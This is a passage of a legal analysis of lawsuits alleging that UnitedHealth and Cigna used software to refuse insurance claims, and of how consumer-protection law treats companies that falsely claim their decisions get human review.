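In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, and other patients later joined them. All the patients had UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plans, and the company had refused to cover their post-acute care, which is nursing or rehabilitation after a serious illness or injury. Some paid for the care themselves and others went without. The case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, is a proposed class action, which means the plaintiffs need a judge's approval to represent everyone the company treated the same way.

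Their complaint concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020. According to the allegations summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the tool compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much post-acute care the patient will need. The tool in Ana's case did roughly the same. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of doctors' judgment, whatever the treating physician recommended, and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from it.

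They also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool was inaccurate, because appeals reversed more than 90 per cent of claim refusals and more than 80 per cent of refusals of advance approval. The figures are plausible, given the inspector general's similar finding about naviHealth, but a high reversal rate doesn't show whether software or a hurried doctor made the original mistake.

The contract claim depends on one sentence in UnitedHealth's policy documents, in which the company told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". They would base these decisions on whether the care was appropriate and whether the policy covered it. The company did not mention artificial intelligence.

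### Why five of the seven claims failed

UnitedHealth argued that the patients had sued too early. Patients must normally finish Medicare's four-level appeals process before going to court, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge John Tunheim excused them in February 2025 because waiting could cause harm that a later payment would not repair, and because they alleged that finishing was practically impossible. They said UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that neared the last level, which ended those cases before a court could hear them.

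A larger obstacle was preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law. The plaintiffs had brought all seven claims under state law. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans supersede "any State law or regulation" on those plans, except for laws on licensing and solvency. The Act displaced only state laws inconsistent with the federal standards until Congress removed that limit in 2003. Judge Tunheim therefore asked whether each claim would regulate the same subject as a Medicare standard or frustrate its purpose.

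Five claims failed this test. To rule on unjust enrichment, the court would have had to decide which medical bills UnitedHealth owed, but Medicare's rules already define the covered services. The claim of insurance bad faith would have required the court to decide whether using nH Predict was reasonable, and Medicare's rules also govern how plans make coverage decisions. Three claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes failed for similar reasons.

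The claim for breach of contract survived because the judge could decide it by comparing what UnitedHealth did with what it had written. He also allowed a claim that the company had breached the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty that courts read into contracts to stop one side from undermining the bargain. He refused UnitedHealth's request to reconsider, but in June 2025 he confirmed that the plaintiffs could rely only on breaches of the terms in its coverage documents.

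Oddly, this means the patients can't sue under state law on the ground that UnitedHealth decided their claims unreasonably, but they can sue on the ground that it decided them differently from how it said it would. If UnitedHealth had never written the sentence about clinical staff and physicians, it could have used the software in exactly the same way without facing the main contract claim.

### UnitedHealth's account of the tool

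UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict refuses anyone care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as a planning tool that estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much therapy they will receive and how much function they may regain. According to the memorandum, it also estimates the patient's risk of returning to hospital and the help they will need after leaving the facility, and shows where similar patients went. Staff can then order equipment or arrange home care in time.

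According to UnitedHealth, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities. They can approve care, but if they can't tell whether it is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. Only the directors can refuse care, and they do so after reviewing the patient's records against Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. UnitedHealth also says it doesn't use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation, so by its account nH Predict would have played no part in a claim like Ana's.

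If all this is true, UnitedHealth probably kept its promise, though the way coordinators schedule their checks leaves room for argument. They use nH Predict to help set when they will next check whether a patient still needs the stay. If the tool predicts 14 days, a coordinator might schedule the check for day 14 and then refer the case to a doctor, who would consider ending the stay at a time the software suggested. A doctor who examines the records properly has still made the decision, but one who treats the date as the expected end of the stay may be following the tool without seeing its prediction.

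The plaintiffs could also use staffing numbers to test the defence. If 122 doctors each spent 125 hours a month on reviews, they would have 15,250 hours in total, enough to spend half an hour on each of 30,500 cases but only three minutes on each of 305,000. UnitedHealth's brief gives the number of doctors but not the number of cases they review.

### The dispute over documents

UnitedHealth wanted the parties to investigate first whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians, and to leave most other questions for later. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to split the case this way, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025). The company then objected to many of the plaintiffs' requests for documents, but in March 2026 Elkins granted requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth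 to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary, lists what UnitedHealth must hand over. The documents include:

- policies, staff training materials and analyses of nH Predict;
- records of the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth;
- pay and performance reviews of the coordinators and medical directors;
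- the membership of its internal AI review board;
- the names of the staff who took part in refusing care to 300 possible class members.

The 300 cases could show whether a doctor read the file, and the pay records could show whether UnitedHealth rewarded doctors for agreeing with the tool. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) links the scope of the order to the plaintiffs' allegations, which focused on whether the insurer had kept its contractual promises. An insurer that promises a particular process may therefore have to show a court how that process works in practice.

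Some of the documents date from January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict. The court wanted them as a baseline. A Senate subcommittee had reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and the tool. The increase is only indirect evidence of a breach, because doctors facing new savings targets could have doubled the refusals by themselves. That would have been just as bad for patients, but it would not have broken a promise that clinicians decide.

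By August 2026 neither side had taken any depositions (sworn pre-trial interviews), and UnitedHealth said the trial was more than eighteen months away. On 1 September the magistrate judge let the company add a new defence, and the *Scheduling Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October. The plaintiffs' request to represent a class had been due on 31 December, but the judge also asked the parties to propose later dates for other steps. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists another scheduling order from 18 September.

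Members of Humana, another large insurer, sued it in a federal court in Kentucky in December 2023, alleging that it also used nH Predict to cut off care. The Minnesota ruling doesn't bind that court, and a contract claim there would depend on what Humana wrote in its own policies.

### Cigna's medical directors

In the Cigna case, doctors allegedly approved the software's decisions in batches of hundreds or thousands, whereas UnitedHealth says that its doctors decide without the software.

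The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, had health cover through employers' plans that Cigna administered. Their complaint concerns a process called PxDx, short for "procedure" and "diagnosis". After a patient has had a test or treatment, PxDx checks the claim against criteria that Cigna has set in advance. A scan that Cigna accepts for one diagnosis might fail the check for another.

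*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) sets out the central allegation that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. They allegedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or 100 hours in total, and never opened the patients' files. At 30 seconds a request, the refusals would have taken 2,500 hours, enough work to occupy ten doctors for the full two months.

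According to the plaintiffs, the plans stated that decisions on medical necessity were made "by a Medical Director". Cigna replied that it had complied, because the plaintiffs themselves alleged that doctors used the system to issue the refusals. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in March 2025. He held that Cigna's reading of the plan, which allowed an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plan's plain language.

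Many employers' plans give the administrator discretion to interpret their terms, and a court then rejects an interpretation only if the administrator abused that discretion. Judge Drozd assumed that this lenient standard applied to Cigna and still ruled against it. Other insurers with a similar term therefore can't count on a discretion clause to protect them.

He also found that the alleged process would violate a California statute that allows only a licensed health professional to refuse care on medical grounds. He thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm, but he did not say how much time would be enough. A doctor who spent two minutes looking at the diagnosis, the procedure and the relevant policy would have a much better claim to have made the decision, but the ruling does not settle whether that would be sufficient.

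In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using the process to speed up payment for common, inexpensive tests and treatments, and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. It denied the allegations about 300,000 refusals and 1.2 seconds, and said it had complied with the plans.

Whether PxDx is an algorithm shouldn't matter much, because the plan term concerns who decides. A simple list of matching codes could replace a doctor's decision as completely as a machine-learning model. Cigna's better argument is the practical one that nobody needs a physician to notice that a routine test doesn't match a diagnosis. That may be a good reason to write a different plan, but the plans in this case allegedly named a medical director as the decision-maker.

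### The patients whose claims never went through PxDx

Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not pursue the legal claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer swore that a refusal through PxDx always generates a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy applied. Cigna had no such letters for these three plaintiffs, who had no evidence to the contrary. Judge Drozd concluded that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims, so it could not have injured them and they lacked standing.

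This is a serious difficulty for anyone who suspects that software refused their claim. The three plaintiffs had guessed wrong about which process Cigna had used. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, alleged that he had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, and the judge held that this gave him enough information to bring some of his claims years earlier. Cigna later denied sending the letter.

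The judge also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits, because none had identified a plan term that covered the specific treatment, but he allowed them to amend the complaint. The three plaintiffs with standing could continue with their claim that Cigna had breached its duties as a fiduciary, meaning someone who must act in the interests of the plan's members. Two of the three could also continue with claims under California's unfair competition law.

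By August 2026 only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as named plaintiffs. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were testifying jointly for this case and a second PxDx class action, in Connecticut. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply on 29 October to represent a class and that written arguments end in March 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

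### What the patients still have to prove

Apart from Cigna's evidence about the three patients, the judges took the factual allegations in the complaints as true, which judges must do when a company asks them to dismiss a case at the start. They decided that the patients would have a claim if the allegations were true. No court has found that nH Predict refused anyone care, or that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a request. Individual trial judges made these decisions, and other courts don't have to follow them.

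The Lokken plaintiffs must first show that the sentence about clinical staff and physicians is a binding promise. UnitedHealth could argue that it only describes in general terms how the company is organised. The plaintiffs have the stronger argument, because the sentence appears in the coverage documents and tells members who makes decisions about their care. Ana would find a binding promise harder to prove with a brochure, since advertising statements don't automatically become part of the contract.

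The plaintiffs must then prove that the software, rather than a person, made the decisions. The contract's wording helps UnitedHealth here. It promised decisions by "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians", so a nurse's decision might satisfy it, and it didn't promise that anyone would read the whole file or ignore a computer's prediction. A doctor who looked at nH Predict's estimate, read the notes and agreed with the estimate would have made a decision in the ordinary sense. The plaintiffs need evidence of something closer to Cigna's alleged process, such as very short review times, doctors who almost never departed from the estimate, or managers who punished doctors for departing from it.

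The plaintiffs also rely on terms that, as they read them, required UnitedHealth to give accurate written reasons for each refusal. A letter that cited a doctor's assessment when the real reason was a predicted discharge date could then be a breach too. UnitedHealth replies that the relevant provision commits it only to explaining why it refused, and that Medicare regulates the contents of the notices.

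To win as a class, the patients must also show that the company treated them alike. That would be fairly easy to show if there were a uniform rule, such as an instruction to follow nH Predict. If some doctors copied the tool's output and others studied each file, the court might have to examine thousands of refusals separately, which would defeat the purpose of a class action. Cigna's process suits a class action better, because a batch of a thousand refusals is inherently uniform.

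### What a broken promise is worth

Suppose Ana's policy promised that a doctor would decide, but software decided instead, and she paid $7,000 for the seven days the insurer refused to cover. Contract damages are normally meant to put people in the position they would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. Ana therefore lost $7,000 if a doctor would have approved the seven days. But if a doctor would also have refused them, she would have paid the $7,000 anyway, so the broken promise seems to have cost her nothing.

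The Lokken plaintiffs' contract claims survived because the judge would not need to decide who was entitled to care under Medicare's rules. But even if the refusal was wrong, a patient who wants the $7,000 back must show what a doctor should have decided, and this could require the court to apply those rules. UnitedHealth would then argue that federal law preempts the claim. The plaintiffs could try to limit the question to what the company's doctors would actually have decided, but a court probably couldn't keep the two questions separate for long.

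The plaintiffs have therefore also based their damages on the price of the insurance. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members paid for a promised review process they did not receive, so the policies were worth less than they cost. The argument applies even to patients whose refusals were correct. If a plan cost $40 a month and members would have paid 5 per cent less for one in which software decided, each member overpaid by $24 a year, which adds up to $2.4 million a year for 100,000 members.

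But UnitedHealth points out that many members of Medicare Advantage plans pay the insurer no premium. Those members can hardly have overpaid, at least in this simple sense. The plaintiffs would also need evidence for the 5 per cent, perhaps from a survey of what customers would pay for review by a doctor.

The company's newest defence against the same theory is the filed-rate doctrine, under which a court may not award damages that amount to replacing a price a regulator has approved. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) explains that the federal Medicare agency reviews each plan's bid and premiums every year. According to UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs now claim that its bids misled the agency and made rates too high, and the doctrine bars such a claim even if there was fraud. The plaintiffs answer that they have sought damages for overpayment since 2023. They cite decisions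 in which courts let policyholders accept the approved price and claim compensation for a service the insurer had promised but not provided.

The plaintiffs' distinction makes sense, because complaining that a service was never delivered is different from disputing its price. But the more their experts rely on the bids to calculate what members should have paid, the more the claim will resemble a challenge to the approved rate. The magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to raise the defence without deciding whether it was correct.

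Other remedies don't require a refund of the premium.

| Remedy | Would it help if the refusal was right? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the refused care | No | The court may have to apply Medicare's coverage rules |
| Part of the premium | Yes | Many members pay none, and a regulator approved the price |
| Damages for a lost chance of approval | Only if approval was a real possibility | Courts disagree about when to award them |
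| A new review by a doctor | It would give the patient a real decision | It may come too late to help with recovery |
| An order to change the process | It would help later patients | It pays nothing for past refusals |
| A token sum for the breach | Yes | It is too small to deter an insurer |

Damages for a lost chance fit the injury best, because nobody can know what a doctor would have decided about Ana in a review that never took place. If a proper review had a 13 per cent chance of restoring her seven days, the same as the share of wrongful refusals in the inspector general's 2019 sample, her loss would be $910. Evidence about the stairs to her flat would make that chance much higher.

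The Cigna plaintiffs have fewer options because the claim for breach of fiduciary duty allows only "equitable" remedies, which don't include ordinary damages. Judge Drozd held that an order to change how Cigna handles claims would qualify, and he postponed deciding on the plaintiffs' request for repayment. For someone whose claim was correctly refused, such an order may be the most sensible remedy, because it would make Cigna provide the process it promised without making it pay for treatment that the plan didn't cover.

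### Could insurers just change the wording?

UnitedHealth could reduce its risk of lawsuits by deleting the sentence from next year's policies. Because the contract claims depend on the company's own documents, future members would lose the main basis for a case like Lokken. Medicare's rules would still entitle them to a clinician's review. But since the February 2025 ruling closed off most other claims under state law, they would have to rely mostly on appeals and on the federal agency to enforce that right.

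A company can't change the wording of policies that have already expired, and the proposed class in Lokken goes back to November 2019. The plaintiffs' lawyers could also present a sudden change as a sign that the old sentence was untrue, although a company may have innocent reasons for making its documents more precise.

Rewording would help Cigna less in California. Cigna could replace "by a Medical Director" with a statement that medical directors supervise an automated process, and a member could no longer complain that the plan promised more. But the state's statute would still forbid automated refusals on medical grounds, and the parties to an insurance contract can't waive a protection that the state has made compulsory. Judge Drozd found that the statute regulates insurance, so federal law doesn't preempt it as it usually would for employers' plans. He reached this finding partly because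 Californians can no longer accept automated refusals in return for a lower premium. The wording matters more in self-insured plans, which states have much less power to regulate.

An insurer could also tell customers that software refuses some claims and that a doctor looks at them only on appeal. Where the law allows such a process, this is the safest wording and probably the hardest to sell. Insurers may be tempted to use vaguer wording, such as "clinicians are involved in our decisions". A patient would struggle to prove a breach of that promise, because a doctor who helped write the software's criteria was involved in some sense. But many customers would take it to mean that a clinician looks at their case, and a statement too vague to enforce as a contract can still mislead people.

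## When a public claim of human review misleads

Suppose Ana's insurer prints "A specialist reviews every decision" in a brochure that isn't part of her policy. The specialist sees refusals 50 at a time, on a screen that shows only each patient's name, a treatment code and the software's recommendation. The specialist could open any patient's file but rarely does, and approves the whole batch with one click. Ana may be unable to enforce the brochure as a contract, but the insurer may still have broken consumer law, which forbids businesses to mislead people even in statements outside a contract.

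In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained that a company deceives if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a matter likely to affect what they choose or do. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company actually misled anyone or intended to.

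### What a reasonable reader would understand

The insurer expressly claims that a specialist reviews every decision. It presumably also implies that the specialist looks at information about the patient and could change the result. The FTC looks for implied claims in the impression that the whole advertisement makes, or "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", as a court once put it. A photograph of a doctor reading a thick file would therefore count against the insurer. If the implication is unclear, the agency can rely on consumer surveys or expert opinion.

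A claim can have several reasonable meanings, and the company is liable if one of them is false, even if only a significant minority of customers understood it that way. If 30 out of 100 customers took "reviews" to mean that the specialist reads the patient's notes, Ana's insurer probably could not defend itself by pointing to the other 70. A company isn't liable for every strange reading of its words, however. The FTC's example is a customer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The insurer would likewise not be liable to someone who expected the specialist to visit her at home. When a company aims its advertising at a particular group, such as elderly people, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it.

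The insurer's best defence is that the sentence is literally true, because a qualified person did look at the screen. Under the 1983 statement, literal truth is no defence if the words create a false expectation and the company leaves out the facts that would correct it. The missing facts here are that the specialist approves refusals 50 at a time and seldom opens a file. Disclosing them in small print on page 14 might not help, since the FTC doubts that fine print corrects a misleading headline. The right to appeal would probably not help either. In a case against the retailer Sears, the FTC held that a money-back guarantee did not excuse deceptive advertising, partly because returning a large item takes time and money, and an appeal can be a greater burden for a patient.

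The insurer is safer if its brochure doesn't mention who decides, because the FTC might then need evidence that customers assume a person does. The FTC once dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because its lawyers hadn't shown that buyers believed local Native people had made them by hand.

Vague praise is fairly safe too. The FTC generally ignores "puffing", meaning exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. "We put people first" probably qualifies, because no one could prove it false from a log of the specialist's work. But a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" could not dismiss the phrase as puffing, because it accompanied grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable. "We put people first" could have the same effect if the insurer printed it directly above the sentence about specialists.

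### Do customers care who decides?

A false claim is deceptive only if it is material. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that businesses usually advertise only what they think customers care about. It also treats claims that significantly involve health as material. A company can offer evidence against the presumption, which could help Ana's insurer defend the word "every". If software issues approvals automatically, the sentence is false for most decisions, but few customers would choose another insurer because nobody had reviewed an approval.

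For refusals, the experimental evidence mostly supports the presumption. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use a health service, and would pay less for it, if a machine provided it instead of a person. This resistance disappeared when the software only supported a human decision-maker. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, found that people judging descriptions of public decisions considered an algorithmic system more legitimate if a human was in the loop, even when the system was likely to make significant errors. The effect was greatest for highly consequential decisions, including healthcare decisions.

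In *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), Yalcin and colleagues found that people reacted better to a favourable decision if a person had made it, but that this difference was smaller for unfavourable decisions. A patient who has just lost seven days of care may not be much comforted to hear that a human refused them. The claim could still be material, because she read the brochure before she knew what the insurer would decide. These experiments mostly used imagined decisions or small stakes, so they are better evidence of what people prefer than of how many would change insurer. A survey about the actual brochure would be stronger evidence.

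The insurer would have a poor defence if it argued that customers are wrong to want a specialist because its software makes fewer mistakes without one. The experiments on reviewers' accuracy suggest that the software could be more accurate alone, but the FTC takes consumers' preferences as given and need not decide whether they are objectively justified. If customers want a person to consider their case, a company can try to persuade them that software is better, but it can't tell them that a person will consider the case when only software will.

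Material information can also affect what people do after they buy something. Ana might accept a refusal because she believes a specialist has already considered the stairs to her flat. Patients appeal only about one in nine refusals by Medicare Advantage plans. The agency treats materiality and likely injury as the same thing, so it could act without working out whether a real specialist would have given Ana the seven days. That question makes damages for breach of contract difficult to calculate.

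### Evidence that has to exist before the brochure

A company can break the law even if its claim turns out to be true. The FTC's policy on substantiation requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it, because stating a fact in an advertisement implies having grounds for it. Suppose the insurer printed its brochure in January because the medical director had assured the marketing department that the claim was true, and nobody checked the logs until June. If that assurance was not a reasonable basis, the insurer broke the law in January, even if the logs later confirmed the claim.

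The agency may still consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, judging the evidence the company already had, or choosing how broad an order should be. In its view, a complaint is often inappropriate if later evidence proves the claim true. The insurer with good logs in June would therefore probably avoid a complaint, but that would be up to the agency.

If an advertiser mentions a particular kind of support, such as "tests prove", it must have at least that. Otherwise the amount required depends on:

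- the type of claim and the product;
- the consequences if the claim is false and the benefits if it is true;
- the cost of obtaining evidence;
- the amount that experts in the field consider reasonable.

The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* describes the required basis for a claim as "competent and reliable evidence". A written policy telling specialists to read the file would be weak evidence of human review, because it shows what they should do, not what they did. The insurer's own logs would be better evidence and would cost little to check, so the insurer would struggle to explain why it hadn't looked at them. A false claim could lead seriously ill people to give up an appeal.

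It is less clear whether the insurer must also show that its specialist catches errors. The insurer doesn't expressly promise accuracy in the sentence, but some customers would reasonably take a specialist's review to mean that somebody competent checks the software's work. The FTC expects companies to anticipate what customers could reasonably infer from a claim and to have evidence for that too. Time logs alone wouldn't be enough, but the insurer could get this evidence by planting errors and having cases reread blind.

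### Three businesses that claimed human review

The FTC has taken action over false claims of human review at least three times. The reviewers were supposed to examine products, academic articles and videos rather than decisions about people, but the practice fell short of the claim in much the same way.

The case most like batch approval involved SmartClick Media, which sold a "Doctor Trusted" seal to 800 websites between 2013 and 2015. Many of the sites offered dietary supplements. Visitors who clicked on the seal saw a certificate stating that the products had been "carefully evaluated by an independent medical doctor". According to the FTC, the company had hired two freelance doctors who reviewed the products on the sites only superficially, without evaluating the products themselves or checking whether the sellers' claims had any support.

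Doctors had therefore done a loose sort of review, but the agency still considered the certificates meaningless. The settlement prohibits the company from misrepresenting the extent to which anyone uses medical or other expertise to evaluate a product. It also imposed a judgment of $603,588, most of which the agency agreed to suspend if the company paid $35,000. The $35,000 comes to about $44 for each website that bought a seal, which is unlikely to deter many imitators.

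The publisher OMICS ran hundreds of online journals and told researchers that other experts rigorously reviewed the articles. The FTC alleged that many articles received little or no peer review, and that many supposed editors had never agreed to work for the journals. In March 2019 a federal judge found the claims about the journals deceptive without a trial, and ordered the owner and his companies to pay $50.1 million. That amount reflected several deceptions, including hidden publication fees, and not just the false claim of peer review.

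An appeal court upheld the ruling, although one judge dissented over the amount. According to the law firm Manatt, the court found "overwhelming" evidence of deception on peer review and other matters, and held that general denials from the company and its chief executive could not counter it. An insurer would be in a similar position if it answered detailed logs by saying that its specialists take their work seriously.

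The third case has the most detailed evidence about working conditions. Aylo runs Pornhub and other pornography sites, and in 2020 it repeatedly stated that human moderators manually reviewed every upload for illegal content. In a complaint filed jointly with the state of Utah, the FTC (2025) alleged that moderators had never reviewed hundreds of thousands of videos on Pornhub and had to work too fast to examine the rest meaningfully. In 2019 the average moderator dealt with 750 videos and 1,400 photo albums in an eight-hour shift. Even if the photos took no time, that left less than 39 seconds for each video, and almost 30 per cent of the videos uploaded to Pornhub that year were longer than ten minutes.

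According to the complaint, Aylo also told moderators in November 2019 to remove no more than 0.6 per cent of the content uploaded to one site and 0.4 per cent on another, whatever the content was. A moderator who had reached the limit had no real power to remove the next illegal video. This is a clear case of the nominal review described earlier, and it would have made a claim of human review misleading even if the moderators had watched every video in full.

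Aylo settled in September 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC announced a $15 million penalty, but its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) suspends it once Aylo has paid $5 million to Utah. The order also bars Aylo from misstating how extensively it reviews content before publication. It doesn't require Aylo to use human moderators, but if Aylo uses them, at least one must watch each item from beginning to end and either listen to all of it or read a full transcript. Perkins Coie's *The FTC And Utah Attorney General Focus On Online Safety* (2025) adds that Aylo may not pay moderators based solely on how much they review.

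Other companies don't have to follow the order, though Perkins Coie notes that such orders often reflect practices the agency wants a whole industry to adopt. The order is relevant to medical review because there, too, the time, pay and authority a company gives its reviewers can contradict what it tells the public about them. It doesn't mean that a doctor must read every page of every medical file. A moderator has to watch all of a long video because a few seconds can make it illegal, whereas three pages of a 40-page file may settle whether a patient needs more care.

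### Lawyers, detectors and listening devices

The FTC's recent cases on artificial intelligence mostly concern companies that exaggerated what their software could do. In September 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" as a substitute for a human lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a lawyer's and had hired no lawyers. The final order, which the FTC announced in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

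Unlike Ana's insurer, which advertises a professional's involvement, DoNotPay presented doing without one as an advantage. The case is still useful here because DoNotPay had not tested its service against a professional's work. A company that compares its service with an expert's work is making a factual claim and needs evidence for it. The insurer would therefore need to test its claim to be "as careful as a specialist" even if it openly admitted that software made every decision.

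Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose text found it was just 53 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing effectively, and now requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any accuracy claim. An insurer could easily make the same mistake in a claim about human review. If its specialists caught 98 of 100 obvious planted errors, and it advertised that they "catch 98 per cent of mistakes", it would be using a result for obvious errors to describe all errors.

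Cox Media Group, a US media company, and two smaller firms claimed that their "Active Listening" service used AI to pick up conversations near smart devices and target advertisements based on them. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the companies were reselling email lists at a large markup. The companies also told potential customers that the people supposedly overheard had "opted in" by accepting some app's terms of service. The agency rejected this claim because clicking through mandatory terms isn't opt-in consent to such an invasive practice. A regulator could similarly reject an insurer's claim that its automated decisions were "reviewed" if an employee had approved a batch of 50 with one click.

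The customers in that case were small businesses, so a software company could be liable for deceiving insurers if it falsely told them its tool included review by clinicians. The two smaller firms faced a second charge for supplying Cox with the sales material it used to mislead others. A software company might face the same charge if it gave insurers ready-made text describing clinician review that doesn't happen. MLex's *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms* (2026) reports that the agency finalised the orders in August 2026, with payments totalling $930,000. None of the companies admitted or denied the allegations, according to PPC Land.

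### Human work sold as software

Some companies have allegedly misled people in the opposite direction, by presenting human work as automated. Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. In January 2025 it settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that protects investors. According to the SEC, Presto had claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking, although people had to intervene in the vast majority of orders. Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with misleading investors who had put in more than $40 million. They alleged that contract workers manually completed the purchases that Saniger attributed to AI.

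Both cases concern investors, who care about different things from patients. A system that secretly needs staff costs more to run and is harder to expand, so disclosing the staff would have lowered the company's value. The drive-through customers may still have received what they ordered. Ana's insurer has the opposite financial incentive, because it saves money by replacing doctors and may keep customers by mentioning them. Who does the work can be a material fact in both situations, even when the output is correct.

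### Who could act against an insurer

The FTC might be unable to act against Ana's insurer. Under the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945, it can apply the ban on deception to the business of insurance only where state law doesn't regulate that business. States do regulate insurance advertising, so their insurance departments would normally handle a misleading brochure. The federal Medicare agency also forbids misleading marketing of Medicare Advantage plans. The FTC has more freedom to act against landlords, employers' software suppliers and lenders other than banks.

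Private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act. They have to use state consumer laws, many of which resemble the Act. A court has allowed two of the patients suing Cigna to continue with claims under California's consumer law.

The FTC also finds it hard to punish a first offence. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not obtain money through the court procedure it had used against OMICS. It can still seek penalties from a company that breaks an existing order, at up to $53,088 a violation according to the FTC. It can also ask a court to fine a company for a first breach if the company has received a notice of penalty offences, such as the one on substantiation, and knowingly does what the notice describes. For most other companies, the likely result of a false claim is an order to stop making it and a negotiated payment.

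### Europe's rule on firm commitments

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 uses a similar test. Under Article 6, a business misleads if it gives false information, or deceives the average consumer with accurate information, and this is likely to lead the consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. These decisions include whether to exercise a contractual right. If a patient in an EU country didn't challenge a refusal because she believed a specialist had examined her case, the insurer could therefore be liable even if the brochure didn't influence her choice of insurer.

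The directive also covers codes of conduct, which matter here because many companies publish principles on responsible AI. A business can mislead by breaking a code if it has told customers that the code binds it, the broken commitment is "firm and is capable of being verified", and the breach is likely to affect a transactional decision. "A doctor examines the patient's records before we refuse treatment" would count as firm and verifiable, since an inspector could compare the refusals with the access logs. "We aim to keep people at the centre of our decisions" would not, because it expresses an aspiration.

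The rule resembles the American distinction between factual claims and puffery, but its legal definition explicitly requires that a commitment can be checked. A company whose code contains only aspirations can't break it in this sense, although the directive's general rule may still apply if the whole presentation deceives people. It's also unclear whether one company's own principles count as a code. The directive describes a code as rules for "traders who undertake to be bound", which suggests an industry agreement, but it also allows a single trader to be responsible for one.

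European authorities can demand evidence for factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the company doesn't provide enough. Unlike the FTC's policy, the directive doesn't make it a separate offence to publish a claim before having the evidence. A company with reliable logs from the relevant period could therefore defend itself even if it first read them after the authority asked for evidence.

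The directive wouldn't help the 180 people Marta rejected, even if her employer had advertised that "a person reads every application". It protects consumers in connection with the sale or supply of products, and a job applicant isn't buying a product from the employer. An employer's false statement to applicants would more likely be an issue under data protection law, which requires organisations to be transparent about automated decisions.

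The UK has similar rules on misleading practices, now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and a stronger way of enforcing them. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's main consumer regulator, has been able to decide for itself that a business broke these rules. It can fine the business up to £300,000 or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of £500 million, the maximum would be £50 million. The company can appeal to a court, but the regulator no longer has to go through years of litigation before it can impose a fine.

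### Would companies stop making promises?

Strict rules could discourage honest companies from mentioning human review. A company can be liable even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone or to convey the meaning at issue, and it can usually avoid that risk by saying nothing. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an insurer with excellent reviewers not to mention them, and customers would lose a way to distinguish that insurer from one with no reviewers.

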